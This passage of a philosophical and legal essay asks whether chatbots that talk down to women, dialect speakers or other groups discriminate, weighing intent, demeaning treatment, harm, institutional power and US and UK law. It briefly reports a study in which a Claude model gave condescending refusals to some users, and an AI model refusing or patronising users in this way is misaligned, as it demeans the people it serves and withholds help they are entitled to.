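Researchers can find the rule a chatbot actually follows without asking about intent. Philosophers often test whether a trait explains someone's treatment by imagining a situation that is identical except for that trait. Researchers can run this test on a chatbot with a paired comparison, in which they give it two prompts that differ only in the trait.

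Sangiuliano credits the philosopher Lily Hu with identifying a weakness in the test, which is that someone has to decide what else to keep the same. In Van Koevering and Field's experiment, swapping a man's name for a woman's made no detectable difference to how plainly models wrote, but adding hedges did. The models treat men and women alike if we hold hedging fixed, but not if we count hedging as part of how many women write. We can't determine from the experiment which comparison to use when deciding whether women get plainer letters because they are women.

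### Attitude accounts and a system without attitudes

On Garcia's account, a chatbot can't discriminate because only persons can, alone or acting together. He argues that rules, customs and systems discriminate only in the sense that people discriminate through them. He "cheerfully" accepts that this rules out indirect racial discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Alexander's original test would require a belief about the user's moral worth, and Eidelson's would require deliberation that discounts the user's interests.

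It is uncertain whether language models have anything like attitudes. Yan and Wu's work on internal activity suggests that models register demographic cues. But a pattern of activity that makes replies simpler isn't necessarily a judgment that the user matters less, and no study of tone seems to have looked for such a judgment. For now, anyone who thinks harm requires certain attitudes has to look for them in people rather than in models.

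The ill will might come from the people who rate replies during post-training. In the 1996 article, Garcia allows that an action can be racist in an extended sense if the agent goes along with others who bear the ill will. So if raters marked down a dialect out of contempt for its speakers, the replies of a chatbot trained on their ratings might reflect that contempt. But raters might equally prefer gentle explanations out of kindness, and a disparity could emerge from thousands of ratings by people who never thought about race or gender.

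Developers' attitudes are a better candidate, because Garcia thinks racism can enter an institution's conduct when people maintain a policy as well as when they design it. He discusses a rise in subway fares that falls hardest on Black passengers. If the voters or their representatives know this and do nothing because they don't care about Black people, keeping the higher fare is racist of them, whatever the reason for introducing it. By the same reasoning, a company that left a disparity in place because it cared less about the affected group would be discriminating against that group.

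Garcia's account doesn't cover a company that neglects its chatbot's tone for everyone, because that carelessness isn't directed at a group. To apply the account, we would need to know whether the company would have fixed a gap in tone if it had affected other users, and outsiders can rarely find that out.

The philosopher Tommie Shelby, in *Is Racism in the Heart?* (2002), objects that Garcia can't explain how people without racial hatred or ill will become complicit in racial oppression. He would define racism as an ideology, a set of beliefs that legitimizes the subordination of a race.

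Another objection comes from the experience of being talked down to. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon described White people who addressed Black people in pidgin and insisted they meant nothing by it. Fanon replied that "it is precisely this absence of will" that insults, since the speaker classifies the listener as primitive without trying to. In *The Racial Veil*, Hernandez uses the passage to argue that the wrong can't lie in anyone's will.

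Garcia could answer that the casualness of Fanon's speakers is itself a kind of indifference, which his account already condemns. That is a good answer for people who could have paid attention and didn't, but it is less helpful for a chatbot, which may produce the same casual manner when there is no one to accuse of indifference.

### Hellman's account of demeaning treatment

Hellman argues instead that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (Hellman, 2014) sets two conditions for treatment to be demeaning. The treatment must express that the people affected are less worthy of concern or respect than others, and it must come from someone with the power to put them down.

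Whether treatment meets the first condition depends on its social meaning. Seating teenagers at the back of a school bus and small children at the front isn't disrespectful, since teenagers like the back and nobody regards them as a lower caste. Requiring Black passengers to sit at the back of the bus in segregated Alabama was disrespectful because of the history and context. Hellman thinks we find a practice's social meaning by interpreting the practice as a whole, not by asking what the bus company intended.

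Whether an act demeans someone also doesn't depend on whether they feel hurt. Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955, kept her dignity and may not have felt inferior. Hellman argues that the city still demeaned her, and that an account requiring humiliation would exclude what should be its clearest case.

Hellman explains the power condition by comparing demeaning someone with giving an order. A boss can order an employee to do something, even if the employee refuses. An employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request. Similarly, Hellman thinks a person without power can insult someone but can't demean them. Critics dispute whether power is necessary, and the answer matters a good deal for chatbots.

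Unequal worth is a demanding standard, and a patronizing explanation may not meet it. Hellman distinguishes between thinking little of someone's abilities and thinking little of her as a person. A music teacher who tells a tone-deaf pupil to mouth the words may be a bad teacher, but he can still regard the pupil as his equal. The easier algebra reply seems to express a low estimate of the student's ability, which alone wouldn't demean her on Hellman's account.

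It is hard to separate ability from standing when someone talks to an adult as if she were a child. Hellman describes how the prison on Robben Island made Nelson Mandela and other Black prisoners wear shorts, while the rest wore long trousers. Shorts were for boys, so the rule gave grown men the status of children. Reinhardt (2024) points out in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* that shorts were also practical in South Africa's climate. If treatment can be both comfortable and demeaning, then a simpler explanation isn't necessarily respectful just because it is useful.

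The comparison is limited because the prison's rule was visible to everyone and belonged to a system of laws that ranked people by race, while a user who gets a simple explanation can't see that somebody else got a harder one. The case for calling a reply demeaning is strongest when the wording alone is demeaning, as with Claude's remark about the fictitious villager's life experience.

Hellman also suggests that conduct that isn't symbolic can express disrespect by failing to take someone's interests seriously, as when an employer refuses to pay for changes that would let a disabled applicant do the job. Her everyday example is a child who leaves dirty dishes for a tired parent. She says such ordinary thoughtlessness isn't demeaning, but may become so when the stakes are as high as the ability to work or marry. One clumsy algebra explanation is closer to ordinary thoughtlessness, but a school's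 only tutoring program would be closer to the employer's refusal if it were consistently worse for one group over years of use.

Reinhardt recommends Hellman's account for algorithms because it doesn't require intent or require victims to feel demeaned. People often don't know how an algorithm has treated them, so they can't feel demeaned by it. The account also covers emergent discrimination, in which harmless-looking pieces of data combine during machine learning to produce a demeaning pattern that no developer planned.

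Reinhardt disagrees with Hellman about why demeaning people is wrong. Hellman argues that it denies their equality with others. Reinhardt, following Immanuel Kant, argues that everyone is owed respect regardless of how anyone else is treated. If Reinhardt is right, a chatbot that demeaned all its users equally would wrong every one of them.

### Accounts based on effects

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, not because of attitudes or social meaning. Harm to people who are already badly off counts for more, and harm can build up across many small acts by different people. On this view, to judge a disparity in tone we need to know only whether it leaves users worse off and how well off they were to begin with.

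Lippert-Rasmussen's account easily covers unintended disparities, but he has to explain why discrimination that harms no one seems wrong. He replies that a man who fires a woman without harming her shows a bad character. This is consistent, but it implies that firing her out of contempt wouldn't be wrong if it didn't harm her, which many people will find hard to accept.

If discrimination doesn't require intent, every statistical difference can seem to count as discrimination. Garcia argues this using the example of an expensive country club. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that the club discriminates against poor people, since poverty is why they can't join, and Garcia replies that discrimination would then be everywhere. By that reasoning, nearly every chatbot would also be discriminatory.

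Neither Lippert-Rasmussen nor Hellman thinks a difference is wrong in itself, so the objection succeeds against that view but not against theirs. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination includes acts that aren't wrong, and Hellman's requires a demeaning message. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino 2022) narrows the objectionable differences in another way, by asking whether using an algorithm deepens or reduces existing racial inequality. It argues that effects matter more than intentions, but that equal numbers for each group are the wrong goal.

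Their test concerns race in the United States, but it extends naturally to gender. Applying it could lead to different conclusions about two of OpenAI's findings. Simpler language for women might reinforce an old assumption that they are less technical, so it deserves attention even at 52%. Slightly more formal replies to Asian names would be harder to connect to any inequality. The drawback is that the test depends on judgments about society, on which reasonable people will differ and which no judge model can settle by comparing replies.

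Eidelson has also moved some way toward this position. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) identifies the objection that predictive algorithms can sustain patterns that undermine people's equal status. This objection has nothing to do with anyone's deliberation.

### Microaggressions without an aggressor

Philosophers who write about microaggressions have had to address intent, since the people who commit them often mean well. Whatever the evidence shows about distress, the question remains how a minor, unintended act can wrong someone.

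In *The Ethics of Microaggression* (2021), Regina Rini defines a microaggression as something that a member of an oppressed group perceives as possibly, but not certainly, an instance of oppression. A woman whose colleague interrupts her may never know whether he would have interrupted a man. The doubt is part of the burden, because she has to keep working out what happened and whether to object.

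This fits a chatbot user's position well, since she sees only the reply she gets and can't usefully ask the chatbot why it used that tone. But microaggressions, as Rini defines them, and tone disparities can each occur without the other. If a chatbot explains algebra in the same patronizing way to everyone, a student from an oppressed group may reasonably wonder whether her name was the reason, and that is a microaggression even though there is no disparity. Conversely, a disparity that nobody suspects is not a microaggression. To prevent microaggressions, a developer would therefore have to reduce condescension in general as well as the gap between groups.

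Christina Friedlaender's *On Microaggressions* (2018) discusses responsibility for microaggressions, whose harm is mostly cumulative. Blaming each person only for their own remark would leave out most of what the victim suffers, but blaming one person for the total would be unfair. Friedlaender draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are guilty of anything. On this view, the important question for a developer is what to do about a disparity from now on.

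In *Algorithmic Microaggressions* (2022), Emma McClure and Benjamin Wald argue that machine-learning systems can also inflict microaggressions, by stereotyping people or erasing them. They build on the category of environmental microaggressions, which come from a person's surroundings rather than from what someone says to them, as in a university hall where every portrait shows a White man. Nobody needs to have intended a message, and there may be no one present to blame. McClure and Wald hold the corporation responsible for what its algorithm does.

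The portraits in the hall are a useful comparison because they show how people can get an unwelcome message from their surroundings without anyone saying it. The comparison is less useful for a slight difference in tone, because everyone who walks through the hall sees the same portraits and can point to them, while a tilt toward simpler language exists only as a pattern across thousands of private replies.

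### Whether words mean anything when nobody is speaking

Hellman's account depends on treatment having a social meaning, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot's text has one. If the wind scratched an insult into the sand, no one would have insulted the passerby who read it. A skeptic could say that a chatbot's condescension is similar, because the words look contemptuous but no one feels contempt for the reader.

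Corvi and colleagues answer that the reader's understanding gives the words their meaning. That explains why the words hurt, but someone could also mistake the scratches in the sand for words. A better answer is that a chatbot's text reaches users because a company built the system, put its name on it and invited people to rely on it. A train operator's recorded announcements count as the operator's own statements even if no employee has listened to them. If a faulty recording insulted passengers, they would expect the company to apologize and wouldn't care much whether anyone had intended the insult.

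Eidelson's deeper objection is that a word's conventional meaning does not seem to make using it wrong in itself. Sangiuliano illustrates this with a tourist who uses a local slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist had no way of knowing its meaning, it is hard to see what was wrong with saying it. If it does hurt someone, or if he should have known, the hurt or his carelessness explains why saying it was wrong.

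One reply is that social meaning can create a special kind of harm. The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni argues that, through its conventional meaning, demeaning treatment damages a person's interest in having others recognize her identity as valuable. This keeps a role for meaning, but it makes the account partly about harm, and it doesn't cover the case of a tourist whose slur nobody understood.

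The tourist example suggests that the social meaning of a chatbot's words is good evidence of a wrong but rarely all that makes them wrong. When a chatbot writes a patronizing sentence, readers are likely to feel insulted, and a developer who looked would have seen why. Both facts matter morally even if the model intended nothing.

Social meaning applies much less to small average differences. No convention makes a 52–48 split in simplicity a sign of contempt, and a pattern that nobody can see can hardly express anything to the public. That could change once a company announces that its chatbot gives one group worse explanations. Its decision to leave them that way would then be public, and people might fairly take it as a message that the group isn't worth the trouble.

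### Negligence and what a developer knows

A rule that required intent would give developers a reason not to check for disparities. A company that never tested its chatbot could truthfully say that it didn't intend to treat anyone worse. Garcia and Eidelson can partly answer this problem, since both condemn some failures to pay attention, and Eidelson's test includes making an effort to learn people's interests. But Garcia's account condemns inattention only when it is based on race, and Eidelson's only when it is a failure to treat someone as an equal, so a company that overlooked everyone's interests might not be at fault under either.

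Negligence is a middle position. A person is negligent if she fails to take the care that a reasonable person in her position would, whatever she intended. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test, under which a person should take a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size.

As an invented example, suppose that testing a chatbot for condescension costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the company could fix cheaply. Left unfixed, the problem would do each of ten million users harm equivalent to losing 50 cents. The expected harm is 0.1 × 10,000,000 × $0.50, or $500,000, which is more than the test costs, so the company should run it. Humiliation has no market price, and anyone who doubts that tiny losses add up to a serious one will also doubt this total. But the example shows why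 large companies have little excuse for not testing, since the possible harm grows with the number of users while the cost of a test hardly changes.

Knowing about a disparity strengthens the case against a company, but a company should also answer for disparities it could easily have found. OpenAI measured its tone disparities and published them. If companies were responsible only for what they had measured, OpenAI would be answerable and a rival that had never checked would not, which would discourage research that users need.

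What a company ought to do also depends on what it has learned. OpenAI found that replies to female names tended to be simpler, but this doesn't show that anyone is worse off. The finding is more a reason to investigate further, with human raters or a study of what users learn, than to change the model at once. By contrast, anyone who read a few of the condescending refusals that Poole-Dayan's team collected from Claude 3 Opus could see the problem. A developer that had read them and still released the model unchanged would need a very good explanation.

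A company that releases a chatbot despite a known disparity foresees the disparity but does not intend it. The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral thought, treats that difference as important. Hellman describes the standard example of two bomber pilots in a just war. One attacks a weapons factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, while the other attacks civilians in order to kill them. The same number of civilians die in each case, but the doctrine permits only the first attack.

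Even this doctrine permits a foreseen harm only if the good that comes with it is important enough, so meaning no harm doesn't by itself excuse a company. If removing a disparity would also stop the chatbot from adapting to beginners who need help, the company might have an adequate reason to wait for a better fix, but saving a week of engineering time would not be an adequate reason.

A company may also have to correct a disparity that was not its fault. In *Indirect Discrimination*, Moreau distinguishes responsibility for the cost of correcting discrimination from culpability for causing it. A developer might carefully test names, dialects and stated profiles, and still miss that its model's replies are condescending to people who write in a variety of English the developer had no reason to check. The developer would not deserve blame for the replies the model had already sent, but the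 developer, not its users, should bear the cost of correcting the model because it built the system and profits from it.

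## Whether harm requires institutional backing

Hellman claims that a person without power can insult people but can't demean them. A similar, popular claim is that prejudice becomes racism or sexism only when it has institutional backing, meaning that organizations, laws or settled practices with power over a group support the group's lower standing. If harm requires such backing, a chatbot's condescension harms a user only when it is connected to those organizations, laws or practices.

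### From institutional racism to prejudice plus power

In *Black Power* (1967), the civil rights activist Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton distinguished individual racism from institutional racism. Their example of individual racism was the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, that killed children. Most of American society deplored it. In the same city, they wrote, five hundred Black babies died each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care. They called this institutional racism, and it drew much less condemnation because it came from respected institutions and was hard to trace to particular people.

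Ture and Hamilton's *Black Power* gives less support than its reputation suggests to the view that racism requires power. They also counted the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham as racism, although the bombers acted as individuals. They defined racism as basing decisions and policies on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group" and keeping control over it, so purpose is part of their definition. When critics called Black Power racism in reverse, Ture and Hamilton replied mainly that its advocates wanted a share in decisions and did not want to subjugate anyone. They also declined to guarantee that the movement would stay free of racism if it succeeded, so they don't seem to have thought Black racism impossible by definition.

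The explicit formula came slightly later, in a 1970 book for secondary-school courses, where Patricia Bidol-Padva defined racism as prejudice plus institutional power. The formula had many academic defenders by the time Hoyt (2012) tried to sort out the competing definitions for teachers of social work in *The Pedagogy of the Meaning of Racism*. Hoyt identifies the sociologist David Wellman as one of the most cited. Wellman described racism as a defense of racial privilege, and the psychologist Beverly Daniel Tatum adopted his phrase "system of advantage based on race". Its defenders usually conclude that anyone in the United States can be prejudiced, but only White people can be racist, because they dominate the country's institutions.

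Hoyt objects that the word "racism" came into common use in the 1930s as a name for the theories behind the Nazi persecution of Jews. It referred to a belief that some races are superior to others. The Nazis needed power to commit genocide, but by this older definition their belief would have been racist even without power. Hoyt also reports that some students think the newer definition excuses Black people who commit similar offenses.

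The history of the word "racism" can't show which definition is more useful, and neither definition determines what harms people. Someone could reserve the word for prejudice backed by institutional power and still think that a bigoted remark from a powerless person harms its target.

### Oppression without an oppressor

Iris Marion Young's *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), first published in 1988, gives a fuller account of structural disadvantage. It begins with the traditional idea of oppression as tyranny by a ruling group, as in South Africa under apartheid. Young argues that the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s widened the idea to include disadvantages that come from "the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society". She attributes these disadvantages to unquestioned norms, habits and the combined results of many people following ordinary rules, and notes that most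 of those who keep the system going are simply doing their jobs.

Young divides oppression into exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. In her discussion of marginalization, she writes that people who depend on welfare agencies face patronizing and arbitrary treatment from professionals who presume to know what is good for them, a close parallel to a chatbot's condescension.

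Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, describes cultural imperialism as a form of oppression in which a dominant group establishes its own experience and culture as the norm, while other groups' perspectives disappear or become stereotypes. A default chatbot tone that suited White users best would be a modest example. Kantharuban's team found such a default in recommendations, but no one has shown it for tone.

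In Young's account, groups can be harmed without anyone acting maliciously. It doesn't follow that every harm needs a structure behind it, because she is describing a condition of groups, and individuals can be harmed in other ways.

### A powerful actor or a disadvantaged group

A requirement of "power" can mean either that whoever is responsible for the treatment must be powerful or that the target's group must already be disadvantaged. These conditions often occur together, but one can hold without the other.

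| Case | Powerful actor? | Disadvantaged group? |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's chatbot talks down to speakers of African American English | Yes | Yes |
| The same chatbot is curt with people who mention an expensive private school | Yes | No |
| An anonymous commenter mocks a stranger's African American English | No | Yes |
| The same commenter mocks a stranger's expensive schooling | No | No |

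Hellman's power condition is about the actor, while Young's account is about the group. In the usual form of the "prejudice plus power" formula, whether an actor has power depends on the actor's group. A White commenter with no influence over anyone would therefore count as having power, and a Black chief executive might not. A chatbot doesn't belong to a racial group, so to apply the formula we would have to look at the company behind it.

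### The same sentence to two readers

Suppose a chatbot explaining mortgages tells a woman, "I'll keep the math simple for you," though she hasn't mentioned any trouble with math. It then says the same to a man in the same position. The woman knows the old assumption that women are bad at math, may have met it often, and can easily hear the remark as another instance of it. The man may find the remark presumptuous, but there is no equally familiar belief about men and math for it to bring to mind.

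The argument for requiring existing disadvantage is that words that don't state a ranking can convey one only to people who already know it. The sentence therefore puts women down as a group but only annoys the man.

Corvi and colleagues add that an utterance can bring a social hierarchy to mind without supporting it, as when someone asks about popular hangouts for the local gay community. To support the hierarchy, the utterance must also present it as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or redraw it. The mortgage sentence could suggest a reason for ranking women lower only if the reader connects it with her gender.

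The argument works for hints but not for open insults. Claude's remark that a subject lay outside a villager's life experience would belittle anybody. The argument also concerns only the demeaning of a group, and an individual can be worse off even when no group is demeaned. The voice assistant experiment suggests that background matters a good deal, but White participants' self-esteem also fell somewhat, even though they lacked that background.

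A strict requirement for institutional backing also works poorly for new social rankings. If chatbots talked down to left-handed people for twenty years, everyone might come to think of them as slow. Under the requirement, the later replies would count as demeaning and the earlier ones wouldn't, even though the wording was identical and the earlier replies had helped create the ranking.

### Where the authority to rank people comes from

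Some speech can change a person's status just by being uttered, if the speaker has authority. For example, only a judge can sentence a defendant. In 1993, the philosopher Rae Langton argued that pornography could subordinate women in a similar way, by ranking them as inferior, if it had the necessary authority. This raised a problem, because ordinary bigots hold no office and yet seem able to subordinate people.

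Ishani Maitra argues that bystanders can give a speaker authority. In her example, a White man on a crowded subway car calls an Arab woman a terrorist and tells her to go home. Other passengers look at him but say nothing, and Maitra thinks their silence gives him the authority he has assumed. In a more innocent case, one of several friends planning a hike starts assigning tasks, and she is in charge if the others go along. Langton's later work develops the related idea that listeners tend to accept the authority a speaker takes for granted unless somebody objects.

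Mary Kate McGowan thinks speakers don't need authority to oppress people. She imagines a man who describes his date to a friend in degrading terms, and the friend then talks about women in the same way. Every remark slightly changes what is acceptable in the rest of a conversation, and this one makes contempt acceptable. McGowan considers the remark oppressive because it also adds to a much larger set of norms that hold women down.

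Critics of Maitra argue that an angry young man who shouted at a wealthy older passenger while everyone looked away might frighten the passenger but wouldn't subordinate the wealthy. If they are right, the bystanders' silence can't fully explain how speech subordinates, and the existing position of the two groups matters as well.

A chatbot normally holds no office either. Corvi's team reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's view that language models shouldn't make declarations, such as marrying a couple or naming a ship, because they lack the authority to bring about such changes. It's also unclear whether a chatbot can assert things in the full sense. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious arguments on both sides and propose treating chatbots as "proto-assertors", which only partly assert things. Such a speaker is unlikely to be able to rank people on its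 own authority.

An organization can give a chatbot authority, as a school would if it used one to sort students into math groups. Without an organization's backing, the authority would have to come from the user, much as the hikers put their friend in charge by going along with her. A student who asks for help and works through the explanation does go along with the chatbot, but she is treating it as an authority on algebra without giving it authority over her.

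A user who trusts a chatbot about algebra may also trust what its tone implies about how much algebra she can handle. People do sometimes defer to chatbots on important questions. In the flood-barrier experiment, most of those who had approved the budget changed their decision after an AI assistant argued against it. Nobody appears to have tested whether users defer in the same way about their own abilities. Unlike a defendant before a judge, a user can withdraw whatever authority she has given the chatbot by writing "I know the basics, just show me the steps", but only if she notices the tone.

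McGowan's account fits chatbots better because it doesn't require the speaker to have authority. Once the chatbot has described x as a mystery number in a box and the student has replied in those terms, childish language is normal for that conversation and may well persist. But this is oppressive in McGowan's sense only if existing norms already disadvantage the student's group.

### Hurt without institutional backing

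People without power can hurt others, and accounts of harm based on well-being count this as harm. An anonymous commenter can leave someone miserable for a week, and a pupil can humiliate a teacher. Hellman can call these acts insults and reserve "demeaning" for acts by the powerful, but that distinction does not make the teacher any better off.

It is also hard to say which groups are dominant, because that depends on the setting. Young notes that the same person can be privileged in one respect and oppressed in another. A lawyer in Lagos who writes Nigerian English may have high standing at home, yet a chatbot might treat her English as a sign of poor education. Speakers of Nigerian English rated ChatGPT's replies as more condescending than American speakers rated theirs. The idea of "prejudice plus power" developed in the United States, and critics say it assumes a divide between Black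 and White and overlooks prejudice among minorities. A company with users in a hundred countries couldn't apply one list of disadvantaged groups to all of them.

The requirement also gives implausible results when a chatbot is colder to a high-status group. Suppose a man and a woman each tell a chatbot that their mother has died and ask how to arrange a funeral. The chatbot gives both a checklist but offers condolences only to the woman. If harm requires a disadvantaged group, the missing condolences can't have harmed the man as a man, even if he feels worse than he would have with the woman's reply.

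Some measured differences disfavor high-status groups. Kearney and colleagues found that two models were somewhat less likely to advise White users to seek medical help than users from most other ethnic groups. A White user who needed a doctor and was steered away from one has lost something important, whatever the status of White people in general. In OpenAI's data, replies to users with male names were also very slightly less encouraging than replies to users with female names.

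Defenders of the structural view can accept all this by limiting their claim to oppression. Naudts reserves the word for groups that face systematic disadvantage across society. He contrasts these groups with "aggregates", people whom an algorithm groups together because of some shared behavior. Members of an aggregate may not know that it exists, and they usually don't face the same barriers elsewhere in life. Naudts thinks data systems can still limit them unjustly, and suggests calling their situation "digital vulnerability".

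Corvi and colleagues make a similar division. They classify insults based on someone's place in a family, group of friends or workplace as "harms of individual characterization", separate from harms that reinforce broad hierarchies such as race or gender. The insults still count as harms, and the separate name keeps researchers from measuring the two kinds of harm together.

The philosopher Marilyn Frye compared oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire could hold the bird but all of them together can. A curt reply from a chatbot is an isolated slight to an executive whom everyone else treats with deference, but it adds to the constraints on a person whose teachers, employers and doctors have also talked down to her. Her group's position makes the reply more serious and gives a developer reason to correct that disparity first, but the grieving man is still harmed.

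### Whether a company's chatbot is an institution

Even if harm requires institutional backing, any widely used chatbot might have it. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people decides how its chatbot addresses all of them, and can change this overnight without asking them. Naudts regards the ability to decide how data systems work, and how much they influence people, as a form of power that most users lack. Drawing on Young and the philosopher Philip Pettit, he also argues that domination exists whenever someone can interfere arbitrarily with other people's choices, even if they never do.

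This is a good argument that the company is powerful, but institutional backing also involves support for a group's lower standing. A supermarket chain has millions of customers too, and its size alone doesn't demean any of them. The company's power also depends on how easily users can leave. A person who dislikes a chatbot on her phone can try another, but someone who has to use a government office's chatbot to claim benefits can't. The state's power is then behind the chatbot's reply, and the situation closely resembles that of the patronizing welfare agencies in Young's essay.

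The opposing argument is that a statistical tendency isn't a policy. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that women should get simpler language, and a 52% to 48% split in a judge's picks isn't a rule that any particular reply follows. People can read a policy, object to it and get it repealed, but few users could know about a tendency this small.

Young would answer that structural disadvantage seldom depends on official policy. Ture and Hamilton would partly agree, since they thought institutional racism could operate without identifiable culprits. But they also thought it relied on widespread anti-Black attitudes, and nobody has traced a disparity in tone to such attitudes.

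A model's tendency arises like a habit, but it operates like a policy because a single company controls it and can retrain the model. By contrast, the less cordial replies to Black names that Giulietti and his coauthors found came from thousands of separate offices, and no one person could have changed them all. Once a company knows about its model's tendency, leaving it in place is a decision, however the tendency arose. The lack of a written rule is therefore a weak defense of a large, known disparity. A better defense of a slight one is that it does little to lower anyone's standing.

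### The same treatment everywhere

Scale may matter even when the people affected aren't already disadvantaged. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this is foolish but doesn't in itself wrong the applicants, because employers have no general duty to applicants to choose sensibly. Refusing to hire people because of their race would be different. In their view, arbitrary criteria become a moral problem when a whole sector uses the same algorithm, because the same people are then turned away everywhere. They note that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same automated system to screen candidates.

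Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same algorithm on the same information, the chance is one in five. Both cases average two wrongful rejections per person, so the average wouldn't reveal the difference. Creel and Hellman add that an algorithm can pass the standard tests of fairness between groups and still repeatedly fail the same individuals.

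Tone could follow the same pattern. If a school's tutor, a bank's help desk and a clinic's booking assistant all ran on one model, and that model treated a certain writing style as a sign of low intelligence, someone who writes that way would meet condescension in all three places. Among human staff, probably only some would have talked down to her. Labels can make this worse because, as Naudts points out, organizations can easily store, share and reuse them. One service could store a note that she needs simple explanations and pass it to another.

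This complaint doesn't depend on her group's history. A rich man could make it too if his odd punctuation prompted the same condescension everywhere. He wouldn't be oppressed in Young's sense, but he couldn't easily avoid the treatment, and people object to institutional power largely because it is hard to avoid.

The comparison with hiring is limited. Creel and Hellman are concerned with lost jobs and loans, and a patronizing explanation is usually less serious. The comparison also requires that each person be treated consistently, and a slight average difference in tone doesn't mean they are. Different companies' models don't all behave alike either. In the biography experiment, nearly all the condescension came from Claude. Uniform treatment is therefore a more realistic worry for the many products built on one model than for the whole industry.

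Creel and Hellman suggest making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness so that the same people don't lose every time. That makes sense for jobs, since even a perfect system has to turn most applicants away. Randomness would be a poor remedy for condescension, because it would spread the insults among more people. Respectful explanations aren't scarce like jobs, so a company can give them to everyone.

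## How discrimination law treats unintended differences

Courts and legislatures have set different rules, depending on the country and the setting, on whether unlawful discrimination requires intent. Most of these rules are older than chatbots, so applying them to a chatbot's reply about algebra takes some guesswork.

### Treatment and impact in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a rule that doesn't mention the trait still puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Only disparate treatment requires intent, which can exist without ill will. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred women who could have children from jobs involving lead, to protect future babies. The Supreme Court still called this disparate treatment, because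 the rule openly sorted workers by sex.

Disparate impact goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that only White employees had held. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company hadn't shown that either one predicted how well people did the work. Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school, which suggested that it meant no harm. The Court still ruled unanimously against the company, holding that good intent does not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and don't measure ability to do the job.

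*Griggs* interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The Constitution sets a narrower rule for governments. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a written test for police applicants that Black applicants failed more often. The U.S. Supreme Court held that unequal effects don't violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose, though judges can infer that purpose from all the facts, including the effects. The Court left it to legislators to extend the stricter Title VII standard to other areas.

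In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court said that discriminatory purpose requires more than knowing about an unequal effect. The government must have acted "because of" the effect, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, a public school would not have discriminated merely by measuring a gap in its algebra tutor's tone and leaving it uncorrected.

If a school supplies the chatbot, the main federal law on race is Title VI of the same Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. For decades, federal regulations extended that ban to disparate impact. Martha Sandoval relied on those regulations when she sued Alabama for offering its driver's license test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held 5–4 that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce the regulations. After that,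 a student whose school's chatbot gave worse explanations to people writing in a certain dialect could complain to the Department of Education about the effect but couldn't sue over it.

### The retreat since 2025

The complaint to the Department of Education is no longer much use either. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed this liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same the following June. The Education Department and the health department followed on the same day in July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

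The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) explains that the Education Department will still pursue intentional discrimination and discriminatory harassment. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and states such as California, New York and Illinois may impose similar duties. The firm expects lawsuits against the new rule, partly because the department issued it without asking for public comment.

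Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its disparate-impact guidelines for employers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court will review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the executive order also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

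In *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organizations to consider race and balance their results, and that the Constitution forbids this. This is a weak objection to correcting most tone disparities, because a developer can stop names from affecting replies without treating anyone according to race. It is a stronger objection to making replies warmer for one group to even out a score.

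The department also counts the cost of looking for unintended disparities as a burden of the old rule. In the negligence argument, by contrast, a test's low cost is a reason to require it. Organizations still have a reason to keep records. Nixon Peabody points out that data showing that a university applied neutral criteria consistently can be its best evidence that it didn't discriminate on purpose.

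### Motive in British law

British law on direct discrimination gives motive much less weight. Mr. and Mrs. James, both 61, went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh council, which admitted people of state pension age free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so only Mr. James had to pay. According to a summary of *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, the Court of Appeal judged the policy by the council's reason for it, which was to help pensioners.

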